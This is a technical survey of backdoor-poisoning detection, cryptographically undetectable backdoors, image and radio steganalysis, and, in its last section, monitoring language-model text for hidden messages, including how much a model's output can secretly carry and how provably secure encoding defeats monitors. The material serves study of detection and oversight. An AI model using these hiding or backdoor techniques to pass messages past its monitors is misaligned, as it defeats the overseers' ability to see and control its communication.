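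If the trigger is sufficiently stronger than the other features and the estimates in step 2 are accurate enough, the strongest group of the right size is exactly the planted set. But an exact search for that group takes far too long, and the search used in practice isn't guaranteed to find it.

The researchers tested eight attacks on CIFAR-10, training 100,000 models for each. To check their assumption, they first ran the calculation with the true planted set. The estimated strengths separated planted from clean examples with an AUROC of at least 0.97 for seven attacks, but only 0.61 for the eighth.

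In that case, 5% of the data was poisoned, and the models had learned the trigger so thoroughly that further examples made no difference. For example, if a model learns a trigger completely from its first 50 examples and each random subset contains about 250, adding more has no effect, so the trigger's strength at that point is zero even though the attack works perfectly. Training on 30% of the data instead of 50% raised the AUROC to 0.99. The researchers diagnosed the problem by plotting the planted trigger's strength, which a defender could not have done without knowing which examples were planted.

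The practical search was less accurate, with an AUROC between 0.74 and 0.96, but still accurate enough to stop the attacks. The table shows how often the retrained models correctly classified images with a trigger. Without an attack, they would classify about 86% correctly.

| Defence | Mislabelled images (four attacks) | Correct labels, adversarially altered images (two attacks) | Correct labels, no such alteration (two attacks) |
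|---|---|---|---|
| None | 11–50% | 42–76% | 52–72% |
| Activation clustering | 11–49% | 51–83% | 57–73% |
| SPECTRE | 20–45% (two attacks tested) | 51–81% | 52–77% |
| Spectral signatures | 13–78% | 85–86% | 72–83% |
| Inverse self-paced learning | 85–86% | 86% | 71–82% |
| Strongest feature | 83–85% | 84–85% | 84–85% |

Inverse self-paced learning assumes that planted examples do not help the model classify clean ones. It did slightly better than the new strongest-feature detector on six attacks, but worse on the other two, where the images had correct labels and no adversarial alteration. The advantage of the strongest-feature detector is therefore that it performs more consistently across attacks.

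The detector removed a fixed 10% of the training data, or 20% in one case, and accuracy on ordinary images fell by 1.6 to 3.3 percentage points. It would remove the same share of a clean dataset. It could also remove rare but legitimate images, since the researchers' example of a strong natural feature is a rare dog breed, for which each extra photograph helps a great deal. CIFAR-10 is a weak test of this risk because it has only ten classes of 5,000 images each.

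### A no-free-lunch theorem

Georg Pichler and colleagues argue mathematically against universal detection in *On the (In)feasibility of ML Backdoor Detection as an Hypothesis Testing Problem*. In their setting, a fair coin decides whether N training items all come from the background P or from the mixture (1 − ε)P + εQ. The detector must determine which, and its error α is the average of its false-alarm and miss rates, so guessing gives an error of ½.

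The main theorem applies even to a detector that receives the whole training set and knows P exactly but not Q. Such a detector is universal if its error is at most α for every P and Q whose total variation distance is at least 1 − β. If β is small, these two distributions barely overlap.

If there are infinitely many possible items, no universal detector does better than guessing. If the number of possible items, |X|, is finite, the detector needs at least

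N ≥ ½ ln 2α + √(¼(ln 2α)² + (β|X| − 1) ln(1/2α))

training items. With α = 10% and β = 0.001, this means at least 10 items for black-and-white images of 4 by 4 pixels, but about 45 trillion for images of 10 by 10 pixels. The requirement for ordinary photographs is beyond any possible collection.

The proof relies on repeats being rare. Suppose the background is spread evenly over a trillion kinds of item. The adversary secretly picks a billion of them at random and draws planted items only from this list. Q is then very different from P, with a total variation distance of about 0.999. But if all 10,000 items in a corpus come from the list, the chance that any two are the same is only about 5%. Without a repeat, the corpus looks exactly like a random sample from the background. The detector's error is therefore at least 45%, even though the whole corpus is planted.

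This construction also shows a limit of the theorem. The planted items are ordinary items from the background, and the proof doesn't require them to affect what a model learns. The theorem rules out detecting every change in the data, which is harder than detecting every change that creates a working backdoor.

Pichler and colleagues do give one example of a working backdoor, though it defeats only one family of detectors. The detector in their example measures data points along a single direction and tests whether the results follow the expected bell curve. An attacker who knew the direction could relabel and move points to change the classifier's decisions without changing the distribution of these measurements. With about half of 150 points planted, the test gave a p-value of 0.24, too high to raise suspicion.

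Universal detection is possible when there are very few kinds of item, because the detector can count how often each occurs and compare the counts with P. Pichler and colleagues prove that this works if

α > 2|X| exp(−2Nε²(1 − β)²/|X|²).

With ten kinds of item, a planted share of 5% and almost no overlap between P and Q, about 106,000 items are enough for an error of 10%. If the planted share is 0.5%, this guarantee requires 100 times as many.

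They also connect the problem to learning out-of-distribution detection, the task of recognising data that do not come from a known source. This task is learnable for a set of pairs of P and Q if, with enough clean samples, the error approaches the best possible for every pair in the set. If the defender can restrict the possible pairs to such a set, a detector with clean samples can do almost as well as one that knows both P and Q. The converse also holds, so whether detection is feasible depends on which backgrounds and attacks the defender can exclude.

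The theorem therefore does not rule out particular filters succeeding against particular attacks. Pichler and colleagues accept that detection can work in specific cases, and conclude that designers should state their assumptions and let the attacker adapt to them. They also criticise most evaluations of defences for testing only backdoored models, which leaves the false-positive rate on clean models unknown.

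### Robust training does not avoid the problem

Manoj and Blum (2021), in *Excess Capacity and Backdoor Poisoning*, prove that, under certain conditions, training a model to ignore triggers is nearly equivalent to filtering out the poisoned data, so it doesn't let a developer skip detection.

The setting is a classifier with two labels and an attacker who adds mislabelled examples with a trigger to the training data. The defender knows every change the attacker might make, and none of these changes alters an example's correct label. When up to a third of the data is planted, a filter that removes enough of the planted examples while keeping nearly all the clean ones is sufficient for robust training on the rest to produce a model that resists every allowed trigger. Conversely, if a training method produces such a model when a share 2α of the examples is planted, it can be turned into a filter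 for data where that share is α, as long as α is at most one sixth.

Robust training can also expose an attack. Suppose the attacker adds a small mark to a handwritten 7 and labels it a 1. The defender requires the model to give each digit the same label with or without the mark, so the model cannot fit both this example and the clean 7s, and its training error rises. Manoj and Blum observed such a rise on MNIST as they increased the share of planted examples.

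Their theory also explains when a background allows a backdoor. They define memorization capacity as the number of separate sets of inputs, all absent from the ordinary data, that a class of models can label in any way while still classifying the ordinary data perfectly. An attack within their framework is possible if and only if this capacity is at least 1 for the sets of inputs that the allowed triggers can produce.

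Suppose a linear classifier uses 1,000 features of a document, and 400 are zero in every ordinary document. The attacker can use any of those 400 as a trigger, so the capacity is at least 400. But if the ordinary data fill a solid region that contains all possible inputs, some linear classifiers have no spare capacity, and no such attack can work. More flexible models can have spare capacity even when the data fill the whole space.

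In these proofs, the number of planted examples that guarantees success depends on the class of models and the desired success rate, but not on the amount of clean data. This agrees with the near-constant number that Souly and colleagues found in language models.

### Backdoors hidden by cryptography

In all these cases, the attacker changes the training data. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) instead considers a dishonest company that trains a model for a client. In one construction, the company alters the model so that it behaves differently when its input contains a valid digital signature, a code that only the holder of a secret key can produce but anyone can verify. Without the key, no efficient program can find even one input on which the altered and original models differ.

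Someone who inspected that model's internals might notice the signature check. A second construction, for networks with one hidden layer, withstands such inspection. The company runs the agreed training algorithm on the client's data and tampers only with the random numbers used to set up the network. A defender trying to distinguish these numbers from untampered ones would have to solve problems about lattices (regular grids of points in many dimensions) that cryptographers believe are intractable.

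The attack does not depend on the variety of the training data. It plants no examples that a defender could filter, and it would work even with a completely homogeneous background. The tampered numbers follow a different distribution from untampered ones, and a defender with unlimited computing time could detect the difference from a moderate number of samples. Total variation distance limits what any detector can achieve, but here efficient detectors fall far short of that limit.

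*Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa, 2026) gives a stronger result for a restricted class of deep networks. The first layer is random, stays fixed during training and compresses n input values into m. The total variation distance between honest and backdoored models is at most about √(m/n), apart from logarithmic factors, so when m is much smaller than n, even a detector with unlimited computing time can barely tell them apart. The backdoor lets its owner change any input and still get almost the same output, even if the change should have affected it.

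Honest networks of this class also contain pairs of different inputs with almost identical outputs, but no efficient program can find them. An unlimited search could find such a pair, but we still couldn't tell whether anyone had planted it, as with the tennis ball. Bogdanov and colleagues also point out that the 2022 lattice-based construction has a weakness, because someone without the key can efficiently find stronger adversarial inputs than the key provides.

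A defender can check each input as it arrives instead of judging the whole model. Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024) study this as a game in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*. The attacker chooses a model, receives a random trigger, and must change the model's output for that trigger while changing at most a fraction η of its outputs overall. The defender sees either the original model with a random input or the altered model with the trigger, and must determine which pair it was given.

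If computing time is unlimited, the defender's chance of error is roughly proportional to η, the fraction of outputs the attacker changes, times the VC dimension of the class of models. The VC dimension is the largest number of inputs that models in the class can label in every possible way. If the VC dimension is 1,000, the defender will almost always succeed when the attacker changes far fewer than one output in 1,000. The defender predicts the original model's answer from the given model's outputs on a small random sample of inputs, repeats this with many samples, and takes a vote. A backdoor that changes few outputs rarely affects these samples.

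This result requires the trigger to be random. If attackers could choose it, they could make the two cases look identical. Christiano and colleagues show that, under cryptographic assumptions, no efficient defence works for every program of moderate size, even when the trigger is random.

A client may still be able to disable a backdoor without detecting it. Goldwasser and colleagues propose that the client supply the random numbers used in training, or average the model's answers over many slightly altered copies of each input. Averaging helps only if these alterations are larger than the change that activates the backdoor, and an attacker who knows their size can design the backdoor to use a larger change.

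### Does knowing the domain help?

The no-free-lunch theorem applies even to a detector that knows the background distribution P exactly, so knowing the background is not always enough for detection. But the proof uses a uniform background, in which every item is equally likely. *Testing with Non-identically Distributed Samples* (2023) notes that among known distributions over a given number of items, the uniform distribution is the hardest to test against, so real defenders may face an easier background.

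The amount of data needed depends on the shape of the background as well as on the number of possible items. *A New Approach for Testing Properties of Discrete Distributions* (2016) gives a test that needs a sample roughly proportional to

(Σ p(x)^(2/3))^(3/2) / ε²,

where ε is the distance to be detected. This is approximately the planted share when planted items hardly overlap with the background. If the background is uniform over a trillion kinds, the numerator is 1,000,000. If it is uniform over 10,000 kinds, the numerator is only 100. A defender who knows that the data consist of a few thousand standard forms is thus in a far better position than the theorem suggests.

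A long tail removes much of this advantage. If 99% of the data are spread evenly over 10,000 kinds and the other 1% over a trillion more, the numerator is about 10,700, up from 100 without the tail. The tail can be ignored if it is much smaller than the planted share, but planted content is often too rare for that. Imperfect knowledge of the background also makes detection harder. *The Price of Tolerance in Distribution Testing* (2021) shows that if a test must tolerate small harmless differences from the expected distribution, the amount of data needed also depends on how hard that distribution is to learn.

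A defender may also know which features should affect the answer. In an example from Manoj and Blum, the defender knows that a wide margin separates the two clean classes and that the trigger is too small to cross it. With enough planted examples, no classifier with that margin can fit the training set, so the defender can tell that the set is contaminated. Similarly, a developer who knows that a hat should never turn a dog into a cat can test for this directly and correct the model. The test works equally well for planted and natural hats, but it does not show which kind the developer has found.

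## Finding hidden messages in images and radio noise

In steganalysis, the length of message a sender can safely hide depends on how well each side knows the background distribution. A sender who knows it exactly can hide messages perfectly. If the sender knows it only roughly but the person looking for messages knows it exactly, the safe length grows much more slowly than the cover, which is the image or signal that carries the message. If neither knows it well, the sender regains much of the advantage.

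### The prisoners' problem

The cryptographer Gustavus Simmons described the standard setting in 1983. Two prisoners want to plan an escape, but a warden inspects everything they send each other. Encryption alone would not help, since an unreadable letter would make the warden suspicious. They must hide their plan inside innocent-looking messages, and they fail if the warden can tell that a hidden message exists, even without reading it. Researchers usually assume the warden knows the hiding method and lacks only the prisoners' secret key, as Vlasov explains in *Empirical Validation of the Square Root Law of Steganography* (2019).

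Christian Cachin turned this into a statistical problem by measuring the security of a hiding method with the KL divergence D(P‖Q) between the distributions of ordinary covers, P, and covers with a message, Q. This reverses the order of P and Q used earlier, but for small changes the two divergences are almost equal.

This divergence limits how well any detector can separate the two kinds of cover. *Capacity of (Imperfect) Stegosystems* (Ker, 2010) presents the resulting limit on a detector's error rates. A detector with no false positives must miss at least a fraction 2^(−D) of the hidden messages, where D is the divergence in bits. With a divergence of 0.1 bits, it misses at least 93% of them.

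Hiding is perfect when P and Q are identical. *Information Forensics and Security* (Barni, Campisi and colleagues, 2023) describes how a sender who knows P exactly can achieve this. An ideal decompression program for P turns the random-looking bits of an encrypted message into covers that follow P exactly. The recipient compresses the cover to get the message back. The payload (the amount of hidden data) can then grow in proportion to the size of the cover.

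Nobody knows the distribution of photographs this well. A language model comes closer to the ideal because it assigns a probability to every possible next word. A sender with unlimited covers doesn't need to know P, and can instead take photographs until one happens to encode the right bits under a secret rule. But hiding 10 bits this way takes about 1,000 photographs on average, and 20 bits takes about a million.

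### The square root law

Most senders alter an existing cover instead. Suppose a cover has n independent elements, such as pixels, and the sender alters a randomly chosen fraction β of them. If unaltered elements follow a distribution p and altered ones follow q, an element picked at random follows p + β(q − p). For small β, the KL divergence per element, in nats, is approximately

(β²/2) Σ (q − p)²/p.

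The term proportional to β vanishes because the differences q − p add up to zero, so the divergence for the whole cover is proportional to nβ². To keep the divergence constant as n grows, the sender must reduce β in proportion to 1/√n. The number of altered elements, nβ, can then grow only as √n, so a cover four times as large allows twice as many changes.

For example, suppose ordinary elements are equally likely to be 0 or 1, while an altered element is 1 60% of the time. A cover with a million elements contains 500,000 ones on average, with a standard deviation of 500. If the sender alters 10,000 elements, the average rises by 1,000, and a warden who counts the ones will often notice. If the sender alters 1,000, it rises by only 100, which ordinary variation easily hides. With four million elements, the standard deviation is 1,000, so the sender can alter 2,000 elements with the same risk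 of detection as altering 1,000 in the smaller cover.

Ker proves a general version for simple covers like these. If the payload grows faster than √n, a warden can detect it almost without error once the cover is large enough, but if it grows more slowly, every detector eventually does little better than guessing. *The square root law of steganographic capacity for Markov covers* (2009) extends the proof to covers in which each element depends on the one before it.

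The payload can grow slightly faster than the number of changes, because the choice of which elements to alter also carries information. Choosing 1,000 elements from a million can carry up to about 11,400 bits, and choosing 2,000 from four million can carry up to about 24,800, which is more than twice as many. Some versions of the law therefore allow a payload proportional to √n log n. Ker adds that the law holds only if the prisoners' secret key grows at least in proportion to the payload.

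### Does the law hold in practice?

In early experiments on real images in 2008, the payload could grow roughly as n^0.53 without becoming easier to detect. Vlasov repeated the experiments for a student project at Oxford with a newer hiding method and detector, using about 9,500 photographs from one camera and 10,000 from seven others. Payloads proportional to √n were about equally detectable at every image size, though √n log n appeared to describe the safe payload more precisely.

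Other experiments suggest that larger covers are safer than the law implies. Planolles, Chaumont and Comby (2023), in *A Study on the Invariance in Security Whatever the Dimension of Images*, hid 0.4 bits per pixel in 256-by-256-pixel images. They used the law, with its logarithmic factor, to calculate that 0.225 bits per pixel would be equally safe in 512-by-512 images. A neural network trained on each size was right 69% of the time on the smaller images and 62% on the larger ones.

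They then adjusted the payloads until another network was right about 76% to 77% of the time at every size. Images with 16 times as many pixels could hold 11.6 times the payload, or growth of n^0.88, compared with only 5 times under the law. The detector may explain part of this difference, since the law describes the best possible detector and a network may not use all the extra evidence in a large image.

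*Secure Payload Scaling in Detector-Informed Batch Steganography* (Dworetzky and Fridrich, 2025) studied a sender who spreads a payload over a collection of 16 to 4,096 images. The sender runs a detector on the images and puts more of the payload where it changes the detector's output least. When the warden, who inspects the images for hidden messages, used the same detector, the payload that kept the warden's error rate at 20% grew as the number of images raised to a power of 0.79 to 0.85, so four times as many images could carry about three times as much.

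They attribute this to images that barely change the detector's output even when filled with hidden data. A larger collection contains more of these images, but the proof of the square root law for content-adaptive methods assumes that they are negligible. The advantage shrank when the sender relied on a poor detector. When an older detector guided the sender, the exponent was 0.50 to 0.66 against wardens that used neural networks. It fell as low as 0.13 when the sender also completely filled the images that looked safest.

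Che, Bakshi and Jaggi (2013), in *Reliable Deniable Communication*, caution against treating the law as universal, since some models of steganography allow a payload proportional to n. Che and colleagues attribute the disagreement to different ideas of which hiding methods are realistic. One such difference is whether the sender can learn. Bash, Goeckel and colleagues (2015), in *Hiding Information in Noise*, describe work in which the sender builds a model of the covers from examples. A larger n gives the warden more evidence but also improves the sender's model, so the payload can grow in proportion to n.

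The law is therefore most reliable when the sender keeps making the same kind of detectable change and the warden knows the covers well. It is a poor predictor of how much hidden data a given detector will miss in a given set of photographs.

### Smooth skies and textured grass

According to Barni and colleagues, changes to a photograph are easier to detect in blue sky, water, out-of-focus areas and overexposed pixels than in sand, grass or trees. A pixel of clear sky is nearly the same as its neighbours, so a detector can predict its value closely and detect a small deviation. Grass varies so much from one pixel to the next that the same deviation could easily be natural.

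Suppose a detector predicts each pixel from its neighbours, and its errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of σ brightness levels. The sender raises or lowers a fraction β of the pixels by one level. If σ is at least about 2, the divergence per pixel is approximately

β²/(4σ⁴) nats.

If σ is 2 in the sky and 8 in the grass, altering the same fraction of pixels produces 256 times as much evidence in the sky as in the grass. The sender can therefore alter 16 times as large a fraction of the pixels in the grass at the same risk per pixel. Even a sunset that ranges from black to bright orange may be a poor place to hide a message, because its colours change smoothly.

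Content-adaptive embedding uses these differences. The sender's software scores each possible change by how easily it might be detected, then encodes the message so that the expected total score is low. Barni and colleagues report that nearly all current methods for images use either such scores or a statistical model of detectability.

Singh, Sur and Mitra (2021), in *Multi-Contextual Design of Convolutional Neural Network for Steganalysis*, compared four adaptive methods on the same photograph. The changes clustered in textured regions, with few in smooth ones. A warden can therefore concentrate on texture, and their detector includes a component that learns where changes are likely. But they mention newer methods that put some changes in smoother areas, where filters designed for fine detail may be less useful.

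Two images of the same size can therefore differ greatly in how safely they hide a message. In *The Cover Source Mismatch Problem in Deep-Learning Steganalysis*, Giboulot, Bas and colleagues (2022) sorted photographs from one camera into a smooth set and a textured set, each with 10,000 images of the same size. They hid messages at the same rate in both sets and trained a neural network on each to detect them. The table shows each network's error rate, which is the average of its false positive rate and its missed message rate, so guessing gives 50%.

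| Processing | Smooth images | Textured images |
|---|---|---|
| Slight denoising | 0.5% | 3.4% |
| Slight sharpening | 7.0% | 29.3% |

Sharpening amplifies fine detail and noise, which help hide a message. Camera noise usually has a similar effect. Giboulot and colleagues photographed the same scenes at different ISO settings, which control sensitivity to light and affect noise. The detection error rate was 10.5% at ISO 160 and 18.7% at ISO 640, but only 7.3% at ISO 320, so camera settings do not perfectly predict how hard a message is to detect.

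### Detectors trained on the wrong camera

In these tests, the detector was trained on the same kind of images it had to classify. A warden rarely has that advantage, because the noise in a photograph depends on how someone took and processed it. *The Effect of the JPEG Implementation* lists studies that have traced differences to the sensor, the ISO setting, the image-processing software, colour adjustments and the compression quality.

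Abecidan, Itier and colleagues (2026), in *Tackle CSM in JPEG Steganalysis with Data Adaptation*, explain how processing changes the background. Noise in a raw image is independent from one pixel to the next. Denoising makes the noise in neighbouring pixels more alike, while sharpening makes it tend in opposite directions. Both change the faint patterns a detector relies on, even though the picture still shows the same scene. Researchers call the resulting loss of accuracy cover-source mismatch.

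Giboulot and colleagues measured it with five cameras, using the same processing software and the same amount of training data for each:

| Camera tested | Trained on the same camera | Trained on a mixture of all five | Trained on the best other camera | Trained on the worst other camera |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Canon EOS 500D | 16.8% | 20.4% | 22.2% | 44.3% |
| Lumix DMC-GM1 | 6.0% | 8.2% | 10.5% | 33.9% |
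| HTC One A9 | 10.5% | 13.4% | 18.3% | 36.9% |
| iPad Pro | 10.2% | 13.5% | 15.3% | 33.9% |
| Nikon D610 | 1.6% | 2.5% | 2.7% | 14.6% |

When the training and test images come from different cameras, the error rate can depend heavily on which camera was used for training. A detector trained on the Lumix had an error rate of 2.7% on the Nikon, but one trained on the Nikon had an error rate of 22.1% on the Lumix. The Nikon's images contained little noise, so they made an easy test but a poor training set.

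Error rates in practice may be higher than these figures. Giboulot and colleagues calculated each rate at the best threshold for that test set, so a badly placed threshold cannot explain the errors. A real warden has no labelled images from the suspect's camera to find that threshold with.

Processing had an even larger effect than the camera. A sensor usually records only one colour at each pixel, and software fills in the other two, a step called demosaicking. One comparison changed only the demosaicking algorithm and kept the camera, settings and scenes the same. A detector trained on images processed with the same algorithm as the test images had an error rate of 1.5%, while one trained on images processed with the other algorithm had an error rate of 49.5%, almost the same as guessing. Image content mattered less, since training on smooth images and testing on textured ones, or the reverse,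 added roughly 1 to 13 percentage points to the error rate when the camera and processing were the same.

How much the mismatch harms detection also depends on the hiding method. *Stego Battlefield* (2026) tested methods that hide one picture inside another. Some detectors failed on covers from a different collection, which suggests they had learned properties of the original covers instead of traces of the message. But for two of the hiding methods, most detectors of a common type remained almost perfect on the new covers.

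A warden may be wrong about Q as well as P, and a change of hiding method could harm detection as much as a change of covers. One detector's F1 score, a measure of accuracy on which 1 is perfect, was 0.98 on the method it had learned but between 0.01 and 0.06 on three others.

### Mixing, choosing or imitating the source

The simplest remedy is to train one detector on many sources. For the five cameras, mixed training added at most 3.6 percentage points to the error rate. In tests with up to seven kinds of processing for each camera, it added at most 6.0. Using older detectors, the same group had found in *Effects and Solutions of Cover-Source Mismatch in Image Steganalysis* (Giboulot, Cogranne and colleagues, 2020) that mixed training needed far more examples than specialised training. Neural networks seem to have reduced the number of extra examples needed. But every camera or kind of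 processing tested was also in the training mixture, so these results do not show how well a mixed detector would handle an unfamiliar one.

Another remedy is to split the background by source. The warden trains one detector per source, identifies the source of the suspect images and uses the matching detector. In *Leveraging Data Geometry to Mitigate CSM in Steganalysis* (2023), Abecidan, Itier and colleagues tested this with 1,000 combinations of denoising, resizing and sharpening. They compared the main directions in which image features varied in each training source and in the suspect images, then chose the most similar source. This comparison needs no labels, and hidden messages hardly affect it.

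The chosen source added more than 5 percentage points to the error rate for only about 2% of the targets, compared with about 9% when a classifier assigned each image to one of eight representative sources. Both methods benefited from a pool of sources made with the same software and the same three operations as the targets.

If no available source is close enough, the warden can try to create one. TADA, a method from Abecidan and colleagues (2026), needs about 500 unlabelled images from the target. It takes raw photographs from another collection and learns a small filter that makes their noise resemble the target's in both covariances and overall distribution. The warden then hides messages in the filtered photographs and trains a detector on the results.

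This can work even if every target image contains a message, because hiding methods are designed to preserve such statistics. In one test, the targets all contained messages and had gone through a denoising filter. A detector that did not account for the denoising had an error rate 50 percentage points higher than one trained on the target. TADA reduced the gap to 2 points.

Abecidan and colleagues also compared the remedies on photographs from three users of the website Flickr, whose processing they did not know. A detector trained on labelled images from the right user had an error rate of only 1% to 3%. The table shows how many percentage points each alternative added:

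| Training data | Sony | Nikon | Canon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same compression settings only | 37 | 30 | 45 |
| Mixture of eight sources | 14 | 7 | 36 |
| Most similar of the eight sources | 27 | 17 | 48 |
| A source chosen separately for each image | 27 | 0 | 35 |
| Source adapted to the target (TADA) | 7–9 | 6–9 | 24–27 |

Choosing a source can work perfectly when the pool has a good match, as it did for the Nikon, but the warden cannot easily tell beforehand whether the pool has one. For all three users, the mixture did better than choosing the most similar source. Adaptation was the most consistent remedy, but its error rate on the Canon images was at least 25%.

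TADA's filter cannot imitate resizing or strongly non-linear processing. It also starts from a single demosaicking algorithm, because earlier studies had found that this step was not the main cause of mismatch. Giboulot and colleagues, however, found that it can matter a great deal. The method assumes that all the target images were processed the same way. For a mixed set, Abecidan and colleagues suggest grouping the images by their noise first.

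Shorter messages are even harder to detect. In *Blind Data Adaptation to tackle Covariate Shift in Operational Steganalysis*, an earlier version of the work, Abecidan, Itier and colleagues (2024) hid half as much data per image. A detector trained on the Sony user's own images was right 92% of the time, compared with 54% for one that matched only the compression settings. The mixture reached 61% and adaptation 68% to 74%. On the Canon images, adaptation reached at most 56%, barely better than guessing.

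### Messages hidden in radio noise

Radio is a simpler setting for separating the effect of noise from the effect of not knowing what the noise is like. The sender either stays silent or transmits a very weak signal, and the warden tries to tell whether the receiver is picking up anything besides noise. Bash and colleagues divide the available time and frequencies into n slots, called channel uses.

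Suppose the warden knows that the average noise power is exactly σ² per slot. Over n slots, the total noise power averages nσ², with a standard deviation of about σ²√(2n). To avoid detection, the sender must keep the total added power small compared with this variation, so the added power can grow only as √n. For very weak signals, the number of bits the recipient can decode is roughly proportional to the total added power, so it also grows as √n.

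Over a million slots, the total noise power has a standard deviation of about 1,400 times σ². If the sender adds a tenth of that standard deviation, a recipient with the same noise as the warden can receive at most about 100 bits. Over four million slots, adding the same fraction raises the limit to about 200 bits. Doubling the noise power at the warden's receiver alone would double the limit, but it would still grow only with the square root of the number of slots.

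The sender and recipient may need to share a secret key, longer than the message itself, that identifies which slots the recipient should examine. Che and colleagues prove that no key is needed if the warden's reception is noisier than the recipient's. Bash and colleagues note that the sender can transmit more if the warden does not know when to listen.

Che and colleagues then consider a warden who is unsure of the noise level. In their model, the sender transmits zeros and ones, and noise flips each bit with a fixed probability. Silence is a string of zeros. The safe payload is of order √n if the warden knows the flip probability exactly, but proportional to n if the warden knows only that it lies in an interval.

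Suppose the warden knows that the flip probability is 10%. In a million slots of silence, the warden expects 100,000 ones, with a standard deviation of 300, so 1,000 extra ones would be conspicuous. If the warden knows only that the probability is between 10% and 12%, with every value equally likely, silence can produce anything from about 100,000 to 120,000 ones, and 1,000 extra ones usually leave the total within this range. In four million slots, the range is four times as wide, so the sender can add 4,000 ones at the same risk.

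Listening for longer lets the warden measure the total rate of ones more precisely, but it doesn't show how much of that rate comes from noise. If the signal adds 0.1 percentage points to a noise rate that could lie anywhere in a 2-point range, then even with unlimited data the warden's true-positive rate can exceed its false-positive rate by only about 5 percentage points.

One criticism of some results of this kind is that they consider only the noise level least favourable to the warden. In the example, an added signal is safest when the noise is low. If the flip probability is already 11.95%, the signal pushes the total above 12% and reveals the sender. Ignoring such cases makes the sender look safer than is realistic. Che and colleagues avoid this particular problem by drawing the noise level at random and averaging over the results.

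The model also favours the sender by keeping the noise level constant throughout the transmission and giving the warden no chance to measure it when the sender is certainly silent. A warden with recordings from quiet periods could narrow the range of possible noise levels. If that range shrank from 2 percentage points to 0.02, the sender would have to reduce the payload by a factor of about 100, but the payload would still grow in proportion to n as long as some uncertainty remained.

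A warden therefore has to handle a noisy background differently from an unknown one. If the noise power is known and the signal is constant, the warden can compensate for twice as much noise by observing four times as many slots. If the noise power is unknown, more observations of the same kind may never be enough, and the warden needs separate information about what the channel looks like when no one is transmitting.

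The same distinction explains the most extreme results with photographs. Hidden messages were very easy to detect in the Canon images with the simplest demosaicking, where a detector trained on such images had an error rate of 0.1%. A detector trained on heavily sharpened versions of the same scenes had an error rate of 49.7% on the simply demosaicked images. It did worse because it had learned the wrong background, not because the photographs contained more noise. Training on a mixture that included the right processing brought the error rate back to 0.1%.

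## Monitoring what language models write

Knowing the exact probabilities that a language model assigns to possible next words helps a sender at least as much as a monitor. The sender can use them to hide messages without changing the distribution of the text, and the entropy of the output limits how long those messages can be.

### Entropy as hiding capacity

If a task allows only one answer, the output is always the same, so it cannot carry a message. With 1,024 equally likely answers, the sender and recipient can agree to assign each one a different 10-bit message.

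The same limit applies when answers are not equally likely. The recipient uses a secret key to recover the message from the text, so different messages need different texts under the same key. The text must therefore be at least as unpredictable as the message. If the text must also follow the model's ordinary distribution, messages can average no more bits than the entropy of the model's output. *A High-Capacity and Secure Disambiguation Algorithm for Neural Linguistic Steganography* (2025) applies this limit to the visible text. Models write in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and different sequences of tokens can produce the same visible text.

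Suppose a model is filling in a form, and at each step one token has a probability of 99% and one alternative has 1%. The entropy is 0.08 bits per token, so 100 tokens can hide about 8 bits, enough for one letter. If the model is writing a story and has eight equally likely tokens at each step, the entropy is 3 bits per token, so 100 tokens can hide 300 bits, or about 37 letters.

Measurements show that constrained tasks leave less room for a hidden message. *WaterMod* (2025) found lower entropy per token when models solved mathematics problems or wrote code than when they continued ordinary web text. *HeavyWater and SimplexWater* (Tsur, Long and colleagues, 2025) describes a model's predictions in code as nearly deterministic. Both papers are about watermarks, which are signals that a model's operator adds to its text so that others can recognise it. Watermarks need the same freedom to choose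 between tokens as hidden messages do.

Even at 0.08 bits per token, a 500-token answer has room for 40 bits. *Semantic Differentiation for Tackling Challenges in Watermarking Low-Entropy Constrained Generation Outputs* (2026) argues that some tasks that seem restrictive have enough entropy over a whole answer to hold a watermark, though token-by-token methods cannot use all of it.

Training also changes the capacity. Yang, Li and Holtzman (2025), in *LLM Probability Concentration*, measured the "branching factor", the effective number of choices a model has for each token, which is 2 to the power of the entropy in bits. Training a model to follow instructions and behave acceptably divided this number by 2 to 5, removing 1 to 2.3 bits per token. At the start of an answer, it could fall from 12 to 1.2 (3.6 bits to 0.26). The branching factor usually fell further as the text went on, although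 unexpected context could raise it.

Pang and Bai (2026), in *Provably Secure Steganography Based on List Decoding*, compared their own hiding method with seven earlier ones on three models that follow instructions. The table gives bits per token:

| Model | Entropy of ordinary output | Hidden by the new method | Hidden by the earlier methods |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 | 0.62 | 0.67 | 0.34–0.63 |
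| Mistral | 0.82 | 0.79 | 0.41–0.81 |
| Qwen2 | 1.56 | 1.60 | 0.74–1.36 |

Two of the new method's figures exceed the entropy in the first column because each method produced its own texts, whose entropy varied slightly. At these rates, an 800-token answer could hide about 540 bits with Llama 3 and 1,280 bits with Qwen2, or roughly 67 and 160 letters.

In *A high-capacity linguistic steganography based on entropy-driven rank-token mapping*, Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) found the same dependence on the model. With three established methods, the hidden message was 3.7% to 5.9% as long as the visible text for a Qwen model, but 3.0% to 3.8% for a DeepSeek model. They attribute the difference to the DeepSeek model's lower entropy.

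Predictable output therefore limits how much a sender can hide safely, but it does not expose a message within that limit. A sender who exceeds the limit must distort the distribution, and a monitor can look for that distortion.

### What provable security guarantees

A language model normally uses random numbers to choose among the likely tokens. An encrypted message that looks random can replace those numbers without changing the distribution of the model's output.

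Pang and Bai define security by a test in which a monitor who lacks only the key receives text from either the hiding program or the model's ordinary sampler and must tell which. The method is secure if no efficient program can do noticeably better than guessing. *Optimal Single-History Tokenization Disambiguation for Provably Secure Linguistic Steganography* (2026) uses a stricter standard, which requires the text to have exactly the same distribution as ordinary sampling for every model that gives each token a nonzero probability. The KL divergence between the two distributions is then zero, which is Cachin's condition for perfect hiding, so the square root law does not limit the message.

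Pang and Bai trained a classifier to recognise the output of the eight methods, and its F1 scores were between 50% and 55%, close to guessing. This alone is weak evidence of security, because three trained classifiers were right only 49% to 57% of the time on the output of Jiang and colleagues' method, which has no security proof. Each classifier in both studies learned from only about 1,200 texts, so a stronger detector might do better against the unproven method.

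The guarantee is relative to the model's own output, not to human writing. Suppose a detector of machine-written text flags 90% of a model's output and 1% of human writing. On a forum where people are supposed to write their own posts, it would flag 90% of the posts that carry securely hidden messages. In a chatbot's output, it would flag 90% of texts whether or not they carried hidden messages, so a flag would not be evidence of one.

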